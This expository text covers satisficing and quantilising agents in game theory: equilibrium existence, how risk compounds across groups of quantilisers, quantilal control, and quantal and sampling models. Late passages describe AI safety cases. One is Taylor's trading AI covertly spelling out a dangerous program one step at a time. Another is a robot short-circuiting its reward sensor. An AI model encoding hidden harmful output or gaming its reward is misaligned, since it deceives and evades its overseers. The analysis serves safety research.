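Milder choice rules can only add equilibria to a game. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) show how many of their best options agents must be willing to accept before almost every game has an equilibrium.

Each agent i has a whole number kᵢ. It accepts an option if fewer than kᵢ of its other options would give it a higher payoff, given what the other agents chose. A set of choices, one per agent, is a satisficing equilibrium if every agent accepts its own option. If every kᵢ is 1, the agents are maximisers and the equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises.

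### A relative standard

Suppose an agent has m options with no ties, and a uniform base distribution gives each of them probability 1/m. The k best options then make up exactly the top k/m of the distribution. An agent that accepts its k best options is therefore the set-valued quantiliser with

q = k/m.

The quantiliser in the bar, which accepted the top two of its four orders, had k = 2. Pradelski and Tarbush take the word "satisficing" from Simon, but unlike his house seller, their agents judge options by rank. An agent with k = 2 therefore rejects its third-best option even if that option is almost as good as the best.

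At k = 2, an agent with only two options can choose either one. On the narrow road, this makes all four profiles equilibria, including the two collisions. If each driver can also choose between normal and slow driving, with slow driving slightly worse, then the two best responses to a driver who keeps left are to keep left at either speed. The game now has eight equilibria, all of them safe, although the road is no less dangerous than before. A set-valued quantiliser with q = ½ avoids collisions in both versions, because it accepts one option out of two and two out of four. A fixed k can therefore have very different effects depending on how the options are listed.

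Pradelski and Tarbush have a good reason for using k to describe people, though. Someone who has time to examine only m − k + 1 of the m options, and takes the best of those, always gets one of the top k, because only k − 1 options go unexamined. This person doesn't need to know the chosen option's rank and may wrongly believe it is the best. Others may pass up the best option on purpose, for example to avoid looking greedy.

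### How many games have an equilibrium

Imagine drawing a game at random, with an independent random ranking of each agent's options for every combination of the others' choices. Agent i accepts any particular option with probability kᵢ/mᵢ, so a given profile is an equilibrium with probability

(k₁/m₁) × (k₂/m₂) × … × (kₙ/mₙ).

There are m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ profiles, so the average number of equilibria is k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ, which is 1 for maximisers.

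With many agents, the number of pure Nash equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and nearly independent events. A Poisson count with average λ is zero with probability e^(−λ), so when λ = 1, about 37 per cent of games have no pure Nash equilibrium. The share is lower in very small games. With two agents and two options each, only the games that cycle like matching pennies lack one, and they make up an eighth of the total.

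If at most one agent may play its second-best option while all the others best-respond, each of the n agents adds one profile on average, so the expected number of profiles, λ, rises from 1 to n + 1. For ten agents, the estimated chance that a game has no such profile is e^(−11), or about 1 in 60,000. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the fraction of games without one shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows. Their bound on the error of the Poisson estimate is too loose to be useful for ten agents, but it is about 0.1 per cent for thirty agents with two options each.

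The theorem lets us choose which agent settles for second best after seeing the game. If we have to choose beforehand, λ is only 2, and adding one such agent to a large group of maximisers helps but still leaves about 14 per cent of games without an equilibrium. The result also means less when the agent that settles has only two options, because its second-best option is then its worst.

"Almost every game" here means almost all possible sets of rankings, with each set given equal weight, much as the power-seeking theorems gave equal weight to every rearrangement of payoffs. The games that people and firms play are not drawn at random, and direct rivals may well be playing one of the exceptions.

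### How much an equilibrium rules out

A rule that accepted every profile would always have equilibria, so Pradelski and Tarbush also measure precision, the share of profiles that are *not* equilibria. With ten agents, four options each and k = 2 throughout, a random game has on average 1,024 equilibria out of 1,048,576 profiles, a precision of about 99.9 per cent. Pure Nash equilibrium is only slightly more precise, but a forecast with a thousand candidates is much less useful than one with a single candidate.

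They prove that precision is close to 1 in all but an exponentially small fraction of games, as long as every agent rejects at least its worst option. They state this for any number of options per agent, but their proof needs an upper limit on that number. For example, if 100 agents have 1,000 options each and reject only the worst, the average share of profiles that remain is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Small values of k avoid this problem. In the least favourable games, precision can be as low as 1/m, where m is the smallest number of options that any agent has.

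### When there is no equilibrium

Suppose two agents each choose a number from 1 to 10. One wants both numbers to be odd or both to be even, and the other wants one odd and one even. Whatever they choose, one of them would prefer any of five other numbers, so its choice ranks sixth at best. The game therefore has no satisficing equilibrium with k = 5 for both agents.

With k = 6, every game of this size has one. Each agent then rejects four options in ten, so together they reject at most 80 per cent of the profiles. In general, if each of n agents accepts a share q of its options, an equilibrium is certain when n(1 − q) < 1, or

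q > 1 − 1/n.

Pradelski and Tarbush show that this limit is exact, since for any smaller share some game has no equilibrium. Ten agents would each have to accept more than 90 per cent of their options to guarantee a stable outcome in every game. In nearly every game, though, it is enough for one agent to settle for its second-best option while the others choose their best.

In a potential game, one common ranking of profiles matches each agent's preferences about every change it could make alone. The profile at the top of this ranking is a pure Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush relax the condition by letting each option rank up to kᵢ − 1 places lower for agent i than it does in the common ranking. Each agent's option in the top profile ranks first in the common ranking, so it is within that agent's own top kᵢ, and the profile is a satisficing equilibrium.

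In their example, firms choose among production processes with shared inputs. If the firms care only about using less crowded inputs, this is a potential game. If each firm also likes to use the same process as one particular competitor when the inputs are equally crowded, the game may no longer have a pure Nash equilibrium, but it still has a satisficing equilibrium with k = 2 for every firm.

### Rank or size of the shortfall

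The ε in an ε-equilibrium limits how far an agent's payoff may fall short of its best, whereas k limits how many better options the agent may pass up. The table shows which of three options each rule allows, given the other agents' choices.

| Payoffs of the three options | Accepted with k = 2 | Accepted with ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 99, 98 | best two | all three |
| 100, 99, 0 | best two | best two |
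| 100, 1, 0 | best two | best only |

When each driver on the road has two options, any ε below 1 rules out the collisions that k = 2 allows. The two rules can also make opposite predictions. In the 11–20 game, two players request money, and a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one shekel less than the other. Here k = 2 predicts high requests. Unless ε is large, ε-equilibrium predicts low requests or makes no prediction.

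For a designer, ε seems the better standard because it limits how much each agent loses by not choosing its best option. But ε depends on the units of payoff, and it requires payoffs whose sizes are meaningful, not just their order. An observer who sees only choices can learn at most how people rank their options, so k suits that observer better.

Pradelski and Tarbush give an efficient method for finding the smallest k that fits a set of observed choices. For example, if a player picks three different options from the same list while everyone else's choices stay the same, that player can't have k = 2. They know of no suitable data for the test, and the laboratory data sets they considered give each player too few options.

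### How agents get there

Agents may never find an equilibrium even if one exists. Pradelski and Tarbush study a process in which agents become active at random times. An active agent picks one of its top k replies to the current profile, each with some positive probability, but keeps its present option if nothing has changed since it last chose. Without this condition, an agent with two acceptable options would keep switching between them forever.

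If every k is at least 2 and the number of options per agent is bounded, the process settles on a satisficing equilibrium with probability 1, except in a fraction of games that shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. The proof relies on an earlier result that, in nearly all games with a pure Nash equilibrium, a chain of best responses leads there from any other profile. Pradelski and Tarbush take a satisficing equilibrium and alter the rankings so that it becomes a Nash equilibrium. The original agents can follow the chain to it because each best response under the altered rankings is among their original top k. But they follow it only by chance, and the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. If every agent has two options and k = 2, the theorem is trivial because every profile is an equilibrium.

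Agents can also search more widely when they are dissatisfied. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) defines a satisficing path as a sequence of strategy profiles in which any agent that is already best-responding keeps its strategy at the next step. The other agents may switch to any strategy, even a worse one. The name is a little misleading, because only an exact best response satisfies these agents. They share a maximiser's standard but don't have to move straight to the best option.

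The freedom to make a bad move can be essential. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Top/Left is the only pure Nash equilibrium and by far the best outcome for both players. But players who start at Middle/Centre and only move to better options never reach it. The column player moves to Right, the row player replies with Bottom, the column player returns to Centre, and the cycle continues. If the column player instead tries Left, both get 0. Both are then dissatisfied and free to move anywhere, so they can reach Top/Left if the row player moves to Top and the column player stays at Left.

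*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* proves that if agents may randomise, every finite game has a satisficing path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium, in at most n moves for n agents. In the proof, the dissatisfied agents repeatedly move in ways that keep them all dissatisfied and make at least one more agent dissatisfied. If eventually nobody is satisfied, everyone can jump to an equilibrium at once. Otherwise, the process reaches a point where some agents stay satisfied after any move that keeps the others dissatisfied. The others then move to an equilibrium among themselves, and a continuity argument shows that the satisfied agents remain satisfied there.

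Suppose both players show heads in matching pennies, so the second player loses. If the second player switches to tails, the first becomes dissatisfied and the usual cycle begins. But if the second player instead shows heads a quarter of the time, neither player is best-responding, so both can switch to tossing a fair coin, which is the equilibrium.

The theorem shows that a path exists, but not that agents can find it. The final jump may require computing a Nash equilibrium, which can be prohibitively hard. Real learners also have to estimate their payoffs, so letting them stop within ε of the best would be more practical. That makes paths harder to build, because agents that are nearly best-responding must also stay put. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* leaves open whether the theorem holds for small positive ε, where agents actually settle for slightly less than the best.

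The theorem fails without randomisation. In another game from *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium*, the players start in a similar cycle, but each is indifferent among all its own options once the other moves to its part of the equilibrium. A player who moves there therefore can't make the other dissatisfied, and they never reach the equilibrium. In two-player games, the theorem still holds without randomisation if at least one player has a unique best response at some pure equilibrium. More generally, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that if dissatisfied agents pick a new option uniformly at random while satisfied ones stay put, the process reaches a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 from every start if and only if a satisficing path exists from every start.

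The idea has led to workable learning methods in some settings. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, consider many agents that each treat the others as part of their surroundings. If each agent can see its own state and the overall distribution of states, their algorithm brings the group to a profile where every agent estimates that its payoff is within ε of the best it could get. Those estimates may be wrong, so the agents may not be close to their true best payoffs.

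### Aspirations that follow experience

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo (1998) examined two satisficers who repeatedly play a game with two options each and adjust their aspiration levels to experience, as Simon proposed. A player keeps its option if the last payoff reached its aspiration level. Otherwise it switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Each aspiration level moves gradually towards the payoffs the player receives, and occasionally changes at random by a small amount. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. Their result covers the prisoner's dilemma, where two maximisers would defect in a single round.

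We can see roughly why with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a long period of cooperation has brought both players' aspirations to 2. If one player then defects, the other gets 0 and soon defects too. Both now get only 1, so they keep switching actions until they happen to cooperate at the same time. Slow adjustment matters because the players would settle for mutual defection if their aspirations fell to 1 before this happened.

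Now suppose they begin with mutual defection and aspirations of 1. A small upward tremble in one player's aspiration makes it dissatisfied, so it tries cooperating. The other, still defecting, gets 3, which raises its aspiration as well. When they return to mutual defection, both may find 1 disappointing and switch to cooperation at the same time. They then get 2 each, which satisfies them both.

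Which outcomes are stable depends on how aspirations change. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) hold aspirations fixed during a round of many plays and adjust them between rounds based on the average payoff. Under this rule, the stable outcomes include any efficient profile that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and also strict Nash equilibria in which neither player would be hurt if the other deviated. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an outcome of the first kind and mutual defection is one of the second, so the players can end up at either, depending on their initial aspirations.

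Michael Macy and Andreas Flache (2002) studied learners that change their *probability* of cooperating instead of simply staying or switching. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated their model with fixed aspirations. In the main example, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Both players have an aspiration level of 2. After each play, a player computes

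s = (payoff − 2)/2,

which is 1, ½, −½ or −1 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If s is positive, the player's probability of repeating its last option moves towards 1 by a fraction ls of the remaining distance, where l is the learning rate. If s is negative, that probability shrinks by a fraction l|s|. The players need no information about each other or about the game.

If both currently cooperate with probability p, the average change in p after one play is

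l(1 − p)(½ − p − p²).

The average change in p, the probability of cooperating, is zero at p ≈ 0.37. The players tend to hover around that value because cooperation and defection both disappoint them often enough. The average change is also zero at p = 1, where they cooperate every time and have no reason to change. Between the two values it is negative, so the players can reach lasting cooperation only through a lucky run of mutual cooperation, which Flache and Macy (2002) call "stochastic collusion". With a learning rate of l = 0.5, one round of mutual cooperation raises p from 0.37 to about 0.52. With l = 1/16, it raises p only to about 0.39, so slow learners need a much longer run and may hover near 0.37 for a very long time.

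The outcome also depends on the aspiration level. Between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. Below 1, mutual defection satisfies them too, so they may settle on that instead. Above 3, no outcome satisfies both, so they can't settle on any.

Even with a suitable aspiration level, occasional mistakes can break cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues found that a little randomness in the players' choices can change the dynamics dramatically. The formula for the average change helps to explain why. Suppose both players are cooperating with certainty and one defects by accident. The defector gets 4 and learns to defect more, while the other gets 0 and learns to cooperate less. With l = 0.5, both probabilities of cooperation drop from 1 to 0.5. With l = 1/16, they drop only to about 0.94, but the average change from there is still downwards. In both cases,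 even if nobody makes another mistake, the chance that the pair never defects again is below 2 per cent.

Karandikar and colleagues' players recover from a defection more easily than Macy and Flache's learners. As soon as they return to mutual cooperation, they are content with it and repeat it, whereas Macy and Flache's learners only become more likely to repeat it. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the theorems from the earlier theoretical work don't apply to Macy and Flache's learners, because that work gives players inertia, a bias towards their most recent option, which these learners lack.

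## How risk grows when several random choices are combined

Taylor's limit covers a single choice, where a q-quantiliser's expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. When several quantilisers choose independently, these factors multiply. If agent i has base distribution γᵢ and chooses with probabilities Qᵢ, then for every profile (x₁, …, xₙ)

Q₁(x₁) × … × Qₙ(xₙ) ≤ γ₁(x₁) × … × γₙ(xₙ) / qⁿ.

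The group's expected hidden loss can therefore be up to 1/qⁿ times what it would be if every agent followed its base distribution.

Suppose three trading programs are quantilisers with q = 0.1, and "sell everything" has the highest payoff for each of them whatever the others do. A person would sell everything one time in ten. The market crashes only if all three traders sell everything, so three people acting independently would cause a crash one time in 1,000. But each quantiliser chooses only from its top tenth, which consists entirely of selling everything, so all three sell and the crash is certain. The risk has grown by a factor of 1/0.1³ = 1,000, the most that the inequality allows.

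Very little has been published on groups of quantilisers. Taylor and the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy studied one agent that makes many choices. Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* treats quantilisers only as sets of acceptable options and leaves other models of agents to a later post. The results here for groups of quantilisers are therefore calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from published theorems.

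To keep the group's factor at 10, each of n agents needs q = 10^(−1/n), which is about 0.46 for three agents, 0.79 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. In a large group, each agent could do little more than sample from its base distribution.

Even 1/qⁿ may be too optimistic, because it assumes that people would also choose independently. Human traders might watch each other and never all sell at once, in which case the true risk among people would be zero. The three separate base distributions wouldn't show this coordination, because each trader could still sell one time in ten.

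### Harms that add up

The factor doesn't grow beyond 1/q if each agent causes its own share of the harm. The group's expected hidden loss is then the sum of the agents' expected losses, each at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution. This is true even if the agents' choices are correlated.

The table keeps the three trading programs but changes what counts as harm.

| Harm | Expected harm under the base distributions | Expected harm with three 0.1-quantilisers | Factor |
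|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each agent that sells | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 if at least one sells | 0.271 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 1 if at least two sell | 0.028 | 1 | 36 |
| 1 if all three sell | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the choices of at most m agents, the factor is at most 1/qᵐ. For example, if a thousand 0.1-quantilisers cause harm only through pairs of agents, the factor is at most 100. A designer therefore needs to know how many agents have to go wrong together to cause harm, which may be far fewer than the whole group.

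*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies a related idea to long tasks split among several trained agents. The user sets an acceptable probability of a large loss, and the algorithm divides it among the agents. It relies on the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. In tests, this gave close estimates of the overall risk. But a limit on each agent's own failures would not account for the market crash, since no single sale is a failure.

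### One quantiliser for the whole group

Another way to keep the factor at 1/q is to let one quantiliser choose whole profiles. It starts from a base distribution over profiles, ranks the profiles by a group payoff, and samples one from the top fraction q. If all three programs sell with a base probability of 0.001, then with q = 0.1 the quantiliser chooses that profile with a probability of at most 0.001/0.1, or one in 100.

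The agents then have to coordinate. On the narrow road, the best two profiles are "both left" and "both right". The drivers pass safely if they draw one of these together, but they collide half the time if each draws a profile separately and plays its own part. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that share a payoff. A central planner can treat their joint choice as a single decision, but that decision problem doesn't determine which of several equally good profiles separate agents will pick.

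A group can fall outside its joint top tenth even when every agent is in its own top tenth and the agents don't affect each other's payoffs. Suppose two agents each have 100 equally likely options. Nine are worth 1,000, one is worth 10, and the rest are worth nothing. If both agents take the option worth 10, each is within its own top tenth, but the total is only 20. About 17 per cent of all pairs (1 − 0.91²) include at least one of the nine best options, and all of these have a higher total.

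When agents affect each other's payoffs, the group's outcome can be much worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is in the top half of each agent's options, but mutual defection has the lowest total payoff of the four possible outcomes.

### One agent, many choices

Taylor found the same multiplication when a single agent chooses repeatedly. In her example, the agent plays two independent games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its payoff. The base distribution is uniform and q = 1/8.

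If the agent quantilises each game separately, both numbers are at least 0.875. If it quantilises the pair, it picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, the joint quantiliser one time in eight, and the separate quantiliser every time. Compared with the base distribution, expected harm is therefore 8 times as high under joint quantilising and 64 times as high under separate quantilising.

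Separate quantilising yields a higher average payoff than joint quantilising, 1.875 against about 1.67. For a fair comparison, we can raise q for each separate choice to about 0.354, so that the factor for the pair is also 8. The average payoff from separate quantilising then falls to about 1.65, slightly below the joint quantiliser's.

The joint guarantee limits gains much more over long sequences. Suppose the agent names 100 numbers instead of two, with q = 0.1. Imitation gives an average total of 50. Quantilising whole sequences gives only about 55, because totals of 100 random numbers are rarely far from 50. Quantilising each number separately gives 95, but raises the worst-case factor from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

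The factors also multiply when one quantiliser learns from another. Suppose developers use the recorded choices of a 0.1-quantiliser as the base distribution for a second one with the same payoff function. The second takes the top tenth of a top tenth, which makes it a 0.01-quantiliser relative to the original distribution of human choices. A third generation would be a 0.001-quantiliser, even though the developers set q to 0.1 each time.

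Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, study a close parallel from other fields' work on risk, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = q and the outcomes come from the base distribution, this average equals the largest expected hidden loss that any strategy within a quantiliser's cap can cause. Gagne and Dayan show that over a sequence of decisions the risk either averages out or multiplies, depending on how one extends the measure from one decision to many.

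If hidden losses add up over time, Taylor's limit of 1/q still holds for the total, so the agent can safely quantilise each choice separately. Taylor warned that this assumption can be badly wrong. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that gives each action probability ½. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI chooses its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, each trade is only twice as likely as under the base distribution. Its risk would be at most doubled if losses added up, but a person trading at random would produce that exact sequence with a probability of ½ to the power of a million.

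A quantiliser that ranks "buy" and "sell" separately each minute, by the profit on that trade, wouldn't write such a program except by chance. Taylor thought separate quantilising is usually not dangerous, and asked whether some assumption about losses could allow it while still ruling out the coded message. The example seems to show that the cap on each step is too weak as a general safety condition, not that separate quantilisers are likely to write such a program.

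### Quantilal control

Kosoy developed the additive case for agents whose actions change their situation. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more. The agent's total payoff is a weighted average of rewards over time that gives later rewards less weight, and its hidden loss is an average of penalties weighted in the same way.

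In place of γ there is a reference policy σ, such as the way a person would act. The designer assumes only that σ has an average penalty of at most η, which plays the role of k. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later times again counting for less. The guaranteed value of π is then

average reward under π − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that π visits most often relative to σ. A quantilal policy has the highest guaranteed value. It limits how often the agent visits each state rather than the probability of each whole sequence of actions, so the factors for successive choices don't multiply.

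For example, suppose a machine can idle, work or rush, for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and can divide its time as it likes. A person spends 50 per cent of the time idle, 40 per cent working and 10 per cent rushing. Let η = 0.3. Copying the person guarantees 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while rushing all the time guarantees 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1. The best policy works 80 per cent of the time and rushes for the other 20. Each share is twice the person's, so this policy guarantees 1.2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

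This is exactly how a 0.5-quantiliser would choose among the three states. In most processes, though, the agent can't divide its time freely among states. A robot may have to cross a dangerous corridor to reach a useful room, so the best policy may not match any top slice of states.

In Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, the solution is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the conditions are linear. Its unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for every state s and action a, the share of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in s taking a. The program makes V as large as possible under these conditions:

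- The shares are never negative, add up to 1, and fit the probabilities of moving between states.
- The agent never visits a state that σ never visits.
- For every state s, V is at most the average reward minus η times the ratio of the agent's time in s to σ's time in s.

The agent then takes action a in state s with probability φ(s, a) divided by its total share of time in s. Standard methods solve the linear program in polynomial time, which means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy had earlier shown how to approximate a quantilal policy to any accuracy, and the linear program gives an exact one. Finding an ordinary optimal policy also takes polynomial time, so this kind of caution doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder. Both kinds of policy can depend only on the current state, but a quantilal policy may need to randomise.

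The method assumes that the designer knows the rewards and how actions lead from state to state. It also protects only against harms that belong to individual states. It could catch the coded message in Taylor's example only if each state included everything in the file so far. There would then be about 2 to the power of a million states, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run.

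A central planner could apply the same method to a team by treating its joint actions as the actions of one agent. The method applies less well to agents that learn separately because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, each agent faces a fixed decision process only while the others keep their behaviour unchanged.

### Equilibrium among quantilisers

The set-valued quantiliser can leave a game without an equilibrium. For example, in matching pennies with a uniform base distribution and q = ½, each player accepts only the better side, just as a maximiser does. Allowing probabilities solves the problem, which is easy to prove by treating a quantiliser as a maximiser with a cap.

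Each agent maximises its expected payoff over the distributions p that satisfy the cap p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q. The distribution γ satisfies this cap, and so does any mixture of two distributions that satisfy it. When the others' probabilities are fixed, the agent's expected payoff is linear in p, so it has a best permitted distribution, and any mixture of best distributions is also best. Payoffs also change continuously with the others' probabilities. These properties meet the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is a standard way to prove Nash's result. Every finite game between quantilisers therefore has an equilibrium, in which each agent's distribution is a best permitted reply to the others' distributions.

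The proof lets agents split probability among tied options in any way, and a fixed rule for ties can eliminate the equilibrium. In the version of matching pennies where the first player gets 3 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, again with uniform bases and q = ½, the second player must show heads a quarter of the time in equilibrium. Both sides are then equally good for the second player, so a rule that splits ties in proportion to the base distribution gives heads a probability of ½ instead. The first player responds by always showing heads, the second switches to tails, and no profile is stable.

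With a larger q, ties may not matter. At q = 0.8, each player can show either side at most 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the first player shows heads and the second shows tails 62.5 per cent of the time each. Each player strictly prefers the side it shows more often but is already at the cap.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative base

Suppose γ describes people who cooperate nine times in ten, and two quantilisers with q = 0.5 play the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defection ranks first whatever the other agent does, so in the only equilibrium each agent defects with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and cooperates with probability 0.8. Both cooperate with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

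| q | Chance that each cooperates | Chance that both cooperate | Chance that both defect | Average payoff against the same kind | Average payoff against a maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As q falls from 1 to 0.1, the chance that both defect grows by a factor of 1/q², from 0.01 to 1. All the cooperation comes from the base distribution. The quantilisers do worse than people would, even though each improves its own payoff given what the other does.

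A maximiser can exploit this cooperation. Against a 0.5-quantiliser, it always defects and gets 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average, while the quantiliser gets 0.2. The quantiliser can't defend itself in a single round because its cap doesn't let it defect more often.

Designers also face a dilemma when choosing q. Lowering an agent's q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its average payoff by 0.8 whatever the other agent does, because it then defects every time instead of one time in five. If both designers do this, each agent averages 1 instead of 1.8. Competing designers may therefore find it hard to keep q at safe values unless they can make a binding agreement.

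### Quantal response

Economists have other models of agents that choose with some randomness. The best known is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. As *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) explains, each agent's payoff for each option is subject to random error. Better options are therefore more likely but not certain. In the usual logit version, the probability of option x is proportional to

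exp(λu(x)),

where λ ≥ 0 measures the agent's precision. At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a maximiser. In equilibrium, each agent responds in this way to the probabilities with which the others actually choose.

*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) notes that logit equilibria always exist but may not be unique. Because the probabilities change continuously with payoffs, the proof doesn't need to let players choose how to break ties. *EvoQRE* (2026) models drivers in traffic simulations and proves existence with Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem, which also covers continuous ranges of actions.

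*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit rule as maximising expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for departing from a uniform base distribution, so the rule doesn't cap the probability of any individual option.

Unlike the quantiliser, the logit rule depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying each exp(λu(x)) by γ(x) gives the logit rule the same cooperative base. With λ ≈ 0.81, it then cooperates 80 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, like the 0.5-quantiliser. If every payoff is ten times as large, the quantiliser still cooperates 80 per cent of the time, but the logit agent does so only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

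The logit rule handles small errors in payoff estimates better. If an error makes cooperation look slightly better than defection, the quantiliser's probability of cooperating jumps from 0.8 to 1 and a maximiser's jumps from 0 to 1, while the logit agent's hardly changes. Gonzales and colleagues show that tiny changes in payoffs can cause similar jumps in Nash equilibrium strategies. They prove that under their version of quantal response, which adds aversion to risk, small errors cause only proportionately small changes in strategy. In tests on coordination games, their agents did about as well as Nash-based agents when playing with the partners they had trained with, and were much more robust when paired with unfamiliar ones.

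### Sampling equilibrium

Randomness can also come from limited experience. In a sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1998, each agent tries every option t times against randomly chosen opponents and adopts the one with the highest average payoff, much as a newcomer to a town might choose a route to work. The population is in equilibrium when newcomers' choices reproduce the existing mix of behaviour.

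Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, found that the outcome depends heavily on t, the number of times an agent tries each action. Let p be the share of the population that cooperates. When t = 1, cooperation looks better only if the agent meets a cooperator when it tries cooperating and a defector when it tries defecting. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

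Cooperation can survive when agents try each option two or more times (t ≥ 2). Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator is g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l. If both g and l are below 1/(t − 1), cooperation looks better exactly when the agent meets more cooperators while trying it than while trying defection. When the share of cooperators, p, is small, the chance of this is about tp, which exceeds p, so cooperation spreads. By symmetry, the chance is always below ½. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the population settles at a cooperation rate between 28 and 50 per cent from any starting mix of the two options. For t = 2, the rate is about 28.2 per cent.

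The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give g = l = 1, which is on the boundary for t = 2, so the outcome depends on how agents break ties. More trials don't always help. For any given l, defection becomes stable once t is large enough, because agents then need more than one lucky meeting to be misled about which option pays better.

The quantiliser cooperates because its base distribution gives cooperation some probability, the logit agent because it makes errors, and the sampler because it wrongly concludes from a few lucky meetings that cooperating is better. Only the quantiliser has a limit on how much more often it takes each option than a person does.

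The models also make different predictions about people. Arigapudi and colleagues compare their sampling model with a survey by Friederike Mengel of 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which people cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average. With two or three trials, the model predicts 24 to 33 per cent cooperation when l is small enough, and none when it is larger. Arigapudi and colleagues call this a good match, although the average lies above the predicted range. In the sessions, people also cooperated less when l was larger, but g had no effect. Quantal response predicts that increasing either one reduces cooperation, whereas a quantiliser's cooperation rate depends on neither, as long as defection ranks first. The effect of l is therefore evidence against the quantiliser as a description of people, unless their base distribution changes with the stakes.

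## Simulated agents given a flawed goal

A cautious design should do less damage than a maximiser when its payoff function is wrong. To test this, researchers build a small world in which they know the true reward, give the agent a payoff function that misstates it, and record the agent's score on both. The main tests of satisficers and quantilisers date from 2017 and 2019, and their agents are tiny by today's standards. The cautious agents clearly beat maximisers, but they mostly failed to beat an agent that copied people.

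### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is false in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward of 1 although the true reward is 0.

If any state might be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well in every world. Each possible world has a mirror world with the same observed rewards, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. The robot can't rule out that the shower's reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

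Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most b of the N states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, meaning that for any α between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − α of the states have a reward of α or more. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error to collect observed reward, can still lose almost all the true reward because it may settle in a corrupt state. An agent that knows about the possible corruption and tries to allow for it can also lose that much.

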